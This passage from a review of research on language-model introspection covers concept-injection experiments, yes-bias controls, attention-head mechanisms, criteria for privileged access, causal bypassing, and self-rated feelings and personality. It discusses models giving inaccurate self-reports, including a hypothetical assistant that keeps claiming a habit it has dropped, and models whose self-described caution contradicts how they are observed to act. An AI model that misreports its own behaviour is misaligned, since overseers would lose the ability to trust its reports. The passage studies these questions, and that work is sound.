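| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten tokens would be right 10 percent of the time. With random patterns of the same size, accuracy was below that, so the models weren't simply responding to the size of the disturbance.

The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, and results varied widely between them. Gemma found the altered token in 84 percent of runs when the labels were digits in order, but in only 39 percent when they were number words in random order. With digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" on just 13 percent of unaltered runs and reported a nonexistent alteration on the rest. The figures for unaltered runs are also imprecise because the test set contained only 30 groups of tokens.

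Zou and colleagues traced the answers to particular attention heads, the model components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran each prompt with and without an injection, copied the output of selected heads from one run into the other, and found two groups of heads with different effects.

Gate heads, in the middle layers, influence whether the model reports a change. When the researchers copied the outputs of 32 such heads from an unaltered run into an altered one, the model answered "none" more often. They also copied the outputs of a separately chosen set of 32 from altered runs into unaltered ones, which led the model to report changes in runs that had none.

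Each model had one or two router heads in a later layer, which help select the token the model reports. When the researchers made these heads attend to a different token, the model tended to report that one instead. If the gate heads carried information about an injection at one token and the router heads about an injection at another, the model usually reported the second token.

Restoring the gate heads to their unaltered state made the model report a position less often, even when the router heads still carried the correct one. A model can therefore contain correct information about where an alteration occurred and still answer that there was none.

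### Whether injection just makes a model say yes

Injection may raise a model's hit rate on yes-or-no questions simply by making it more likely to say "yes" to anything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) suspected this in *Detecting the Disturbance* and tested Llama 3.1 8B by comparing logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each token. If the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no" by x, then "yes" is e^x times as likely as "no".

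Without an injection, the difference on the question about injected thoughts was −3.96, which made "no" about 52 times as likely as "yes". A strong injection at the first layer raised the difference by 3.19. If any rise above the baseline counts as detection, the model was right 97.3 percent of the time at this setting. But the same injection raised the difference by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two rises had a correlation of 0.999 and were almost equal in size. Llama's apparent detection came entirely from a general shift towards "yes".

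Lindsey had anticipated this problem. He injected the same concepts into Opus 4.1 while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no", and it did not answer "yes" more often.

This control is less decisive than it looks because it counts answers instead of measuring their probabilities. Suppose an injection adds 4 to the logit difference on every question. If the difference starts at −4 on the question about injected thoughts, the probability of "yes" rises from about 2 percent to 50 percent. If it starts at −12 on a plain question of fact, the probability rises from 0.0006 percent to 0.03 percent, and the count of answers will not change. Control questions are therefore most informative when the model is less certain of the answer.

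Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used such questions on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on plain facts, but by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest change on the injection question was 39.1 points. Under several prompts, the probability shifted more on the confusing questions than on the injection question, so part of the effect on the injection question may have come from uncertainty rather than detection.

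Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested much larger models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer, Qwen detected 54 percent of injections and Llama 32 percent, with incoherent answers excluded. Neither model gave a false alarm, but the researchers did only 30 and 50 sham runs.

Their control questions resembled the real one more closely than Lindsey's did. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about as often when asked whether someone had injected a thought into another model as when asked about itself. At the other layers, it still said "yes" to some strange questions. At one setting, it did so 29 percent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often to the question about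 its own injected thoughts than to any of these questions, so a bias toward "yes" explains some of its hits at those layers but not all of them.

Lederman and Mahowald also examined runs in which the models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often between 10 and 1,000 times as high as on sham runs. On unrelated questions, injection lowered this ratio. A general shift towards "yes" can't produce both effects. Using a ratio also avoids the weakness of counting answers.

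*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers another reply, based on experiments with Gemma 3 27B. If a model reported an injection only because the pattern contained a "yes" component, reversing the pattern should push it towards "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, subtracted one pattern from the other, and injected the result and its reverse separately. In 23 percent of 1,000 pairs, the model reported an injection both times. A single component can't explain these cases, though the researchers accept that it explains a good part of the difference between concepts.

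Researchers can also avoid the problem by not asking yes-or-no questions. Hahami and colleagues told Llama that one of ten sentences contained an injected thought and asked which. The model was right up to 88 percent of the time. A general shift towards "yes" wouldn't explain this accuracy, because it doesn't favour any sentence number. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, the model identified the stronger injection up to 83 percent of the time. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers injected concepts at later layers.

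However, the question about ten sentences reveals that an alteration exists. The test has no unaltered runs, so it can't measure a false-alarm rate. A model could find every alteration when told to look for one and still be unable to tell whether a run had been altered at all. Zou and colleagues correct this by including a "none" option, and Llama's errors on unaltered runs show why it is needed.

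### Detection that does not reach the answer

Macar and colleagues also traced how Gemma 3 27B arrives at its answer. They used a separately trained approximation of the model to break its computation into features, each responding to a particular kind of content. One group, which they call gates, promotes the answer "no" and is active by default. Hundreds of thousands of others, called evidence carriers, respond weakly to different alterations. When enough evidence carriers are active, they suppress the gates, and the model can report an injection. When the researchers returned the most important gates to their normal activity on altered runs, the detection rate fell from about 40 to 10 percent.

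This arrangement resembles the one Zou and colleagues found, but it involves different components. Switching off attention in a whole layer made little difference to detection in Gemma 3 27B, likely because the two tasks differ. Zou and colleagues altered a single earlier token, and only attention can carry information from that token to the point where the answer begins. In Lindsey's procedure, the injection continues while the model answers, so the alteration is already present at that point.

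The default "no" seems to come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The base version of Gemma gave false alarms on 42 percent of sham runs and detected about the same share of injections. The researchers also tested versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of training. The model began to distinguish injections from sham runs only after direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns which of two answers people or graders prefer. Training on good answers alone didn't have this effect.

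Training models to refuse requests also suppresses their reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the component of Gemma's activations associated with refusal, its detection rate at a moderate injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. They describe this as evidence of an ability that normal prompting doesn't bring out.

In signal detection terms, the new rates correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 1.8. A model with the same d' and a higher threshold could have a hit rate of 10.8 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, which would look like zero in most experiments. Removing the refusal component may have lowered Gemma's threshold for reporting an injection without making it better at telling altered runs from sham runs.

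Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model detects internally and what it reports. They injected a concept only while their Qwen model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then asked whether a concept had been injected. They fixed the wording of that exchange in advance, so the text contained no clue. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one.

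The researchers then used a technique called the logit lens, which takes the model's last step, where it converts activations into token probabilities, and applies it to an earlier layer's activations. This gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. On injected runs, the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

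Changing the prompt made more of this signal appear in the model's answers. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 percent after an injection and to only 0.8 percent without one. A vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient, accompanied by meaningless filler text, worked even better, so the explanation may not have worked by informing the model. Accuracy with the vague question was 84 percent, averaged over injected and uninjected runs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 percent.

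Lindsey's 20 percent measures how often Opus 4.1 reported an injection when he asked in a particular way. Given these results, the model may have registered more than it reported.

### Training models to report alterations

A developer could train a model to give more accurate reports. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open-weight models to say whether someone had injected a concept and which one. They used 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. Before training, no model detected more than about 8 percent of injections. Afterwards, detection rates ranged from 43 percent for Llama 3 8B to 95.5 percent for Qwen 2.5 32B, which also named 71 percent of the concepts correctly. No model gave false alarms on unaltered runs.

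The ability was narrower than these figures suggest. Rivera and Africa injected one trained model, Gemma 2 9B, with new patterns extracted by other methods. The model detected them at least 64 percent of the time when they pointed in nearly the same direction as the training patterns, but less than 10 percent of the time when the direction was very different. It had learned to recognise one family of patterns rather than alterations in general. Ferrara's trained copy of Qwen may have the same limitation, because its test patterns, though new, were of the same kind as its training patterns and at the same place in the model.

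Training also had side effects. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 83 to 13 percent, although weakening the effect of the training by a tenth recovered some of the loss without reducing detection. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1 percent of harmful requests before training and 23 percent afterwards. Detecting an injection also did not help the models resist it. When Rivera and Africa injected patterns that favoured a wrong answer, all five models they tested this way gave that answer more often after training.

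In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained small models to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection. The accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters rose from 9.6 to 60.6 percent, averaged over many layers and strengths. The paper also reports that the skill carried over to comparing the strength of two injections, which the model had not been trained to do. Average accuracy on that task rose from 30 to 52 percent, only slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The better evidence of transfer is that accuracy at the best combination of layer and strengths rose from 50 to 100 percent after training.

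### Why the results differ

The models in these studies differ greatly in size, and larger ones generally do better. In the 2026 paper by Hahami, Sinha and Jain, the smallest Llama could not identify the altered sentence, while models with 2 billion or more parameters could. Ferrara's largest model has about 15 billion parameters, compared with 235 and 405 billion for the models Lederman and Mahowald tested. But size can't explain everything, because different tests of Llama 3.1 8B also give very different results:

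| Study | Alteration | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara | Not a concept; layer 16 | Did your computation change? | AUROC 0.48 (guessing: 0.50) |
| Hahami and colleagues | Concept; 40 settings | Did you detect an injected thought? | No effect beyond a general shift towards "yes" |
| Hahami and colleagues | Concept; best setting | Which of ten sentences? | 88% (guessing: 10%) |
| Zou and colleagues | Concept from a screened list; best setting | Which of ten tokens, or none? | 44% (guessing: 10%) |

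Accuracy depends heavily on the setting. Rubin and colleagues asked a 32-billion-parameter base model which of nine sentences they had altered. It was right 89.6 percent of the time when they injected at the first layer and 37.7 percent when they injected six layers later. Hahami, Sinha and Jain report that their 8-billion-parameter Llama found the altered sentence every time at the best setting, but only 17 percent of the time on average. Researchers who search for the best setting learn what a model can do under ideal conditions. Ferrara did not search for concepts and settings that would make his models' reports succeed. He kept the layer fixed in his main tests, though he also tried other layers.

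Zou and colleagues also screened the concepts. They measured how accurately each model located a larger set of concepts, kept the 300 it located most accurately, and tested it on 100 of those. This was reasonable because they wanted to study how successful detection works. But their 44 to 66 percent is not an estimate of how often these models would locate an arbitrary concept.

The kind of alteration matters too, but models can report meaningless alterations and miss meaningful ones. They mostly failed to report random patterns of ordinary strength in Lindsey's experiment and scored below chance on them in Zou and colleagues' test. But half of Rubin and colleagues' injections were random, and the model must have located at least 79 percent of these for its overall accuracy to reach 89.6 percent. Those injections were four times as large as a typical activation, so models can report a strong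 enough disturbance even when it means nothing. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) finds that the language models it covers did not report injected pain states, which do have a meaning.

The form of the question also affects what a model needs to succeed. Rubin and colleagues' base model located most alterations despite having no training as an assistant, but Macar and colleagues found that base models can't tell altered from sham runs when the question is yes or no. A model choosing among nine sentences only has to find the one that stands out most, while a model answering yes or no also needs a threshold for how much disturbance counts as an alteration. Base models seem to lack a useful threshold.

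When Qwen3 235B detected an injected concept but named the wrong one, it guessed "apple" three quarters of the time, regardless of which concept Lederman and Mahowald had injected. They infer that the model detects that something is unusual without identifying what it is. *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a 2026 critique, goes further and questions whether a model needs to examine its own state at all to detect an irregular trial.

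A model may also name a concept correctly without detecting anything, because injecting "lightning" makes the model more likely to say "lightning". In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), the evaluators wrote the beginning of the model's answer, including the claim to detect an injected thought. The injected concept was then the most likely next word for 49 of 101 concepts in one model and 93 of 99 in another. These counts don't measure whether either model would have claimed to detect an injected thought on its own.

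*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of six models that accept images as well as text. When shown a plain grey image, Gemma 3 27B reported 45 percent of injections, and in 35 percent of runs it also named the concept without claiming to see it in the image. It gave three false alarms in 972 runs. When the researchers asked only for the first word that came to mind, the same injections led it to name the concept in 3 percent of runs, so a greater tendency to say the word doesn't account for the result.

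They chose the layer and strength using 50 of their 150 concepts. The model succeeded 38 percent of the time on those 50 and 33 percent of the time on the other 100, so choosing the best setting had inflated the result only slightly. None of the other five models showed the same ability. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, reported 61 percent of injections but named only 3 percent of the concepts.

Gemma's rate is higher than the 20 percent Lindsey found for Opus 4.1, but the two experiments used different concepts, prompts and grading, so they don't show which model is better. Lindsey finished his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so his figures can't be used to judge the frontier models of late 2026.

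Gemma did much worse when the task changed slightly. When the image showed an object unrelated to the injected concept, the share of fully correct reports fell from 35 to 3 percent. Under a reworded prompt, with nothing injected, the model reported an injected thought for 93 percent of pictures of objects. It named associations with the pictured object, such as "temptation" for an apple. A developer who measured false alarms with the original wording and a grey image would have expected almost none.

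## Access: an accurate report can still be a guess

When someone asks a chatbot what it is, it may answer that it is a transformer-based language model. The transformer is the network design behind most current language models, so the answer is usually accurate. But as Lindsey points out, a model can give this answer without inspecting its own architecture, because its developer trained it to. A different kind of network given the same training would wrongly call itself a transformer.

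A model has access to a state if the state causes the model's report internally and the model doesn't infer the report from its own output or from general knowledge. The transformer answer is accurate without access, like a good heartbeat count from someone who can't feel their heart but knows their usual rate.

### Criteria for access

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to meet three further criteria: grounding, internality and metacognitive representation.

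A report is grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The transformer answer is accurate but fails this criterion, while a report in another of Lindsey's experiments passes. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word, "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept "bread" into the activations for the earlier sentence, the model claimed it had meant to say the word. Across 50 tests, such injections made the model disown the word less often. Injecting the concept after the forced answer had no similar effect, so the claim depended on the model's state before the word appeared. The claim was therefore grounded, but it was false, because Lindsey had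 chosen the word.

Internality requires this causal influence to stay inside the model, without passing through text the model has already written. A model might report that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules, based on recent replies that look out of character. This report fails because any reader of the conversation could draw the same conclusion. A report of an injection in the model's first few words passes, because the model has not yet written anything that could reveal the injection. The reports that Zou and colleagues scored also pass, because each was only one token long.

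Metacognitive representation means that a model registers a fact about its own state before or while reporting it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it is about to say "love", and asks what it is thinking about. The model starts with "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer the question, and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The report is accurate, but the model registered nothing about itself until it had finished the sentence.

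A better test is to ask the model whether it notices any unexpected thoughts, because an urge to say "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey argues that if a model answers yes after an injection and no otherwise, it must have internally represented at least that something was unusual. He treats this as indirect evidence and has not identified such a representation inside a model.

### Reports inferred from the model's own text

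In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" definition under which a report is introspective if it is accurate and some causal process links it to the internal state it describes. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini's description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. They reject this report as an imitation of human writers.

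Comsa and Shanahan count one model's report about its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, as introspection. They set Gemini's temperature low and asked the model to estimate whether it was high or low. Gemini noted that its responses had been consistent and not very creative, and concluded that the temperature was relatively low. The report fits their definition because the temperature shaped the text and the text led to the answer, but it fails Lindsey's internality criterion because Gemini relied on that text.

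Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes, she can correctly report that she has a fever without introspecting.

They also repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models, asking for "factual", neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models reporting on their own sentences did no better than other models that were given the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than guessing.

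These results are good evidence that the models were judging the style of the text. However, temperature is a poor test of access in general. It takes effect only after the last layer, so it doesn't affect the activations that produce the first token. A model could fail this test and still have access to states that are represented in its layers.

### Comparing a model with an outside observer

People usually know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others don't have. Song and colleagues use privileged access as their criterion for introspection. Under this criterion, a model must obtain information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

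In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had already compared models with outside observers. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its answer to a given prompt would be, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They then trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On sets of prompts that neither model had trained on, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for GPT-4o predicting Llama.

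The advantage also held in the other direction. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent for a Llama model trained on GPT-4o's behaviour. A difference in general ability can't explain both results. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the gap either.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out what they would answer before writing anything and then reading off the property in question. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review, which a model probably can't work out before it starts writing.

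*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers a different explanation. The many differences between two models trained on different data could make each one better at predicting itself without any introspection. The paper compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than one would expect from its similarity to itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond to a given input.

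Whether a model counts as having privileged access also depends on what the observer is allowed to do. Anyone who can run Llama can find the second character of its answer by giving it the prompt. This takes about as much work as asking Llama for a prediction and is far more reliable. Under a strict reading of Song and colleagues' criterion, Llama would then not have privileged access, although they cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence that it does. The strict reading suits a developer who can easily test the behaviour and so doesn't need to ask the model.

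An observer can also be much simpler than a language model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examine an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025). In that experiment, models received sentences with labels computed from their own activations, then predicted the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier that used only the input words, as represented before the first layer. It predicted the labels at least as well as the models did, so the models could have guessed them from the sentences.

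A related test used labels that had no connection with the sentences' meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label. This removes the evidence for access in that experiment, but a model might still have access to states it uses in its ordinary work. The new labels followed an arbitrary pattern in the activations that the model may not use for that work.

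### Detecting that something is unusual

Concept injection avoids this problem because the alteration doesn't appear in the input. Singh and colleagues accept that the method tests privileged access, but question what the models detect. "Someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are both true after an injection and both false on sham runs, so hit rates and false-alarm rates can't show which of these facts the model is responding to.

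To separate them, Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" runs, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unaltered. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both distinguished injections from sham runs, yet they often classed the gaslight runs as injections. The researchers then let the models choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and no alteration. Llama scored near chance and chose altered activations too often, while Qwen strongly favoured "no alteration".

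One of Lindsey's experiments seems to be evidence against this. He injected a concept into Claude models while they read an unrelated sentence, then asked them either to name a word related to the concept or to copy the sentence exactly. All the models did both well above chance, so they could evidently keep an injected concept separate from the text. But he did not ask them whether an injection or the text had caused an unusual state, which is what Singh and colleagues' models failed to identify. Singh and colleagues could not inject concepts into Claude, because only Anthropic can alter its activations.

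Lederman and Mahowald ask whether detection depends on which concept the experimenter injected. The frequent wrong guess "apple" suggests that it doesn't, and three further experiments with Qwen3 235B support this:

- They put the name of the injected concept into the conversation beforehand, as if the model had said it. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.
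- They stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but with injections in the later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often.
- They recorded when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words on average for one of the layers.

These results fit the idea that the model first detects a disturbance and then guesses its content, while the continuing injection gradually pushes the guess towards the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to the argument by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) that people often make up explanations of their own mental processes.

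Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found some sensitivity to content, recovering up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept they had injected. That is roughly enough to narrow a list of equally likely concepts to a third of its length. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept can make a word more likely without the model recognising the injection.

A model that detects an anomaly in its own activations already has a kind of access to them, even if it doesn't know the anomaly's content or origin. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* concludes from the gates and evidence carriers in Gemma that the model detects a real anomaly in its internal state. A gaslight prompt also changes the activations, so a model that reports something unusual after one may be right about its state and wrong only about the cause.

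This access covers only part of what the model reports, so each claim in a report needs its own evidence. If Qwen reports that someone injected a thought about apples, the claim that something is unusual may depend on the model's internal state. The word "apples" is probably a guess, and the idea that someone injected the thought comes from the prompt.

Singh and colleagues use "introspection" in the strong sense only for models that represent their own states as states. They describe a simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could be reliable without any self-monitoring. A developer who only wants an alarm might accept it, but it would miss any alteration that left the activations below the threshold. Singh and colleagues suggest testing whether detection extends to other kinds of abnormality, which would also help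 this developer. Rivera and Africa's trained Gemma model, for example, mostly missed patterns very different from its training examples.

### Do a report and a behaviour share a cause?

A developer can inject a passing thought into a model, but a lasting preference usually comes from training, which can change the model's behaviour and its reports separately. Suppose a developer trains a model on examples of risky choices. The model might learn to take risks and independently learn to call itself a risk-taker. Its report would be accurate, but would stay the same even if the model later became cautious. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this "causal bypassing" because the cause of the report bypasses the state that the report describes.

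In October 2026, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested for a shared cause directly. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, for instance to pick a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had five random weights, p₁ to p₅, for attributes such as noise and price. The right choice was the option with the higher value:

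value = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the option's score on attribute i, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest possible scores. The training data contained choices but not the weights. Atkinson and colleagues inferred the model's actual weights from its choices and asked it in separate conversations what weights it had used.

An early version of the model already chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between the weights inferred from its choices and the intended ones. But the weights it reported correlated at only about 0.25 with the inferred ones. With more training, the correlation for its choices rose to 0.92 and the correlation for its reports to 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report its weights.

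They then trained 32 copies of each version on one new character per copy. All the copies chose well, but only those built on the later version reported their weights accurately. For each copy, the researchers estimated how much every newly trained component contributed to its choices and to its reports, and calculated how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the copies that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't.

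Reports relied most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate group, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate group. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference stored in later layers may come too late for the mechanisms that put it into words.

They checked these estimates by switching on only the components that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the full effect. This is evidence that their choices and reports drew on the same stored preference, which would not happen under causal bypassing.

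The test distinguishes groups better than individual models. Similarity had a standard deviation of 0.26 among accurate reporters and 0.10 among inaccurate ones. If the scores followed bell curves, a cut-off at 0.21, halfway between the two groups' averages, would misclassify about 31 percent of the accurate reporters and 10 percent of the inaccurate ones. Some of the accurate reporters with low similarity may be what Atkinson and colleagues call correct confabulators, which give the right weights without drawing on the preference behind their choices.

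### What numeric ratings of feelings measure

Researchers also ask models to rate their feelings, and Anthropic has used such ratings in assessing its models' welfare. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested what these ratings measure in eight open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, then tracked the probe scores through 100 ten-turn conversations. At each turn they asked questions such as how happy the model was "right now", on a scale from 0 to 9.

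Where ratings rose significantly with the probe score, the score measured before the question explained only 2.0 percent of the variance in ratings on average, while the score measured at the start of the answer explained 13.6 percent, a correlation of only about 0.37. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell.

The question itself changed the state, shifting the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of an ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous answer shifted the score just as much.

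The ratings have some grounding in the model's activations, because altering the activations along a probe's direction changed the average rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points. But the ratings were not specific to each feeling. A rating was more strongly linked to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and feeling. The models' ratings of themselves also closely followed their ratings of the user. A developer who treats a happiness rating of 7 as a measure of the model's state during the preceding conversation is therefore probably mistaken.

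The probes may measure the emotional tone of a text instead of a state of the model, and at the start of the answer they may partly pick up the number the model is about to give. Larger models might rate their states more accurately, though Martorell and Bianchi found that larger models' ratings didn't match the state before the question any better.

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected pain states that went unreported still changed behaviour and could be read at the point where the answer formed. A model could learn to name such a state without error, but without that training its reporting rate exceeded the rate in matched control runs in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. A reassuring self-rating may therefore mean only that the state did not affect the rating.

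### When access matters

Access matters little when an outsider can predict the behaviour equally well. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5 percent of the time, so a developer could rely on either model's predictions.

Whether a report is a guess matters much more when the model changes in a way that its training did not describe. Suppose a medical assistant's training documents say that it always asks for a patient's weight before suggesting a dose. The assistant says it does this, and in tests it does. The developer later trains it to give shorter answers, and it stops asking. Nothing in the new training mentions the habit, so the assistant still claims to have it. The earlier tests would have given no warning,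 because the report and the behaviour agreed every time.

A developer can test for this problem by changing a model's behaviour and checking whether its reports change to match. Binder and colleagues tried this with the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour. They trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. The predictions partly followed the change, which they would not have done if the model had only memorised facts about its old behaviour. But at least 42 percent matched neither behaviour.

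## Self-rated ability: what models say about their own powers and traits

A model can also make general claims about itself, for example that it knows the limits of its knowledge or seldom gives in to pressure. Heartbeat researchers collect similar claims from people through questionnaires that ask how well they sense their bodies. Such claims are easy to collect, and a developer might use them to anticipate a model's behaviour in situations that are hard to test.

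Three kinds of question are easy to confuse here:

- ability: "How good are you at noticing your own mistakes?"
- tendency: "How often do you add warnings that nobody asked for?"
- confidence: "How sure are you that this answer is right?"

A claim of ability should be checked against test scores, a claimed tendency against samples of behaviour, and a confidence rating against the correct answer to the question it concerns. A model's answers about ability and confidence can also differ without contradiction. A model that correctly calls itself poor at long division may still be certain, and right, that 84 divided by 2 is 42. Checking a model's claimed caution against its exam results would repeat a mistake made by heartbeat researchers, who compared how often people noticed their hearts with how accurately they counted beats.

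### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists often describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire. They then tested the models on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (the tendency to go along with a user's opinion). In the sycophancy test, a model answered a moral dilemma, then received it again with a user's opposing view, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

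About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance, so the scores had some relation to behaviour. But only 52 percent of the significant links ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, and chance would give 50 percent. Telling a model to play an agreeable character sharply raised its agreeableness score but had no significant effect on its sycophancy.

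One possible explanation is that human traits don't describe language models well. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 questions about behavior specific to models, such as refusing harmless requests. He asked 25 models from 17 developers each question 30 times. He then used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, and found five groups.

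To measure behaviour, Contreras gave every model 20 ordinary user prompts, five times each, producing 2,500 answers. Three AI judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The last column of the table shows how closely the models' self-descriptions matched the people's ratings.

| Trait | A high score means that the model says it | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and structures its answers | 0.18 |
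| Deference | stays within the request and withholds judgement | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 |
| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of help | 0.40 |

Agreement with the models' self-ratings averaged 0.09. People and AI judges agreed much better with each other, at 0.51, so the models differed in ways observers could see. Guardedness is the clearest failure because human ratings were most reliable for that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

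Only verbosity shows a match, with a correlation of 0.40 between the models' self-descriptions and human ratings. This is a fairly good result, because the human ratings were noisy enough that even a perfect self-description would have correlated with them at only about 0.55. It is still uncertain, since with 25 models the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. Models that called themselves verbose also didn't write significantly more words, so their self-descriptions may reflect unrequested extras rather than length.

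The results also depend on who does the rating. For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings from AI judges but only 0.18 with ratings from people. A developer who used only AI judges would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked.

### Questions about one specific behaviour

Broad traits predict particular actions poorly in people as well, with correlations that seldom exceed 0.20. Psychologists get better predictions by asking what someone intends to do in a specific situation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this with 11 models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Before a card game that measures risk-taking, for instance, they asked models how much they agreed with statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully".

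They repeated each test under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and questionnaire version. One version might favour avoiding losses and the other seeking gains. The questionnaire and the task came either in the same conversation or in separate ones. For each model, they then calculated whether stated intentions or attitudes rose and fell with behaviour.

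| Behaviour | Link in the same conversation | Link across separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour itself |
|---|---|---|---|
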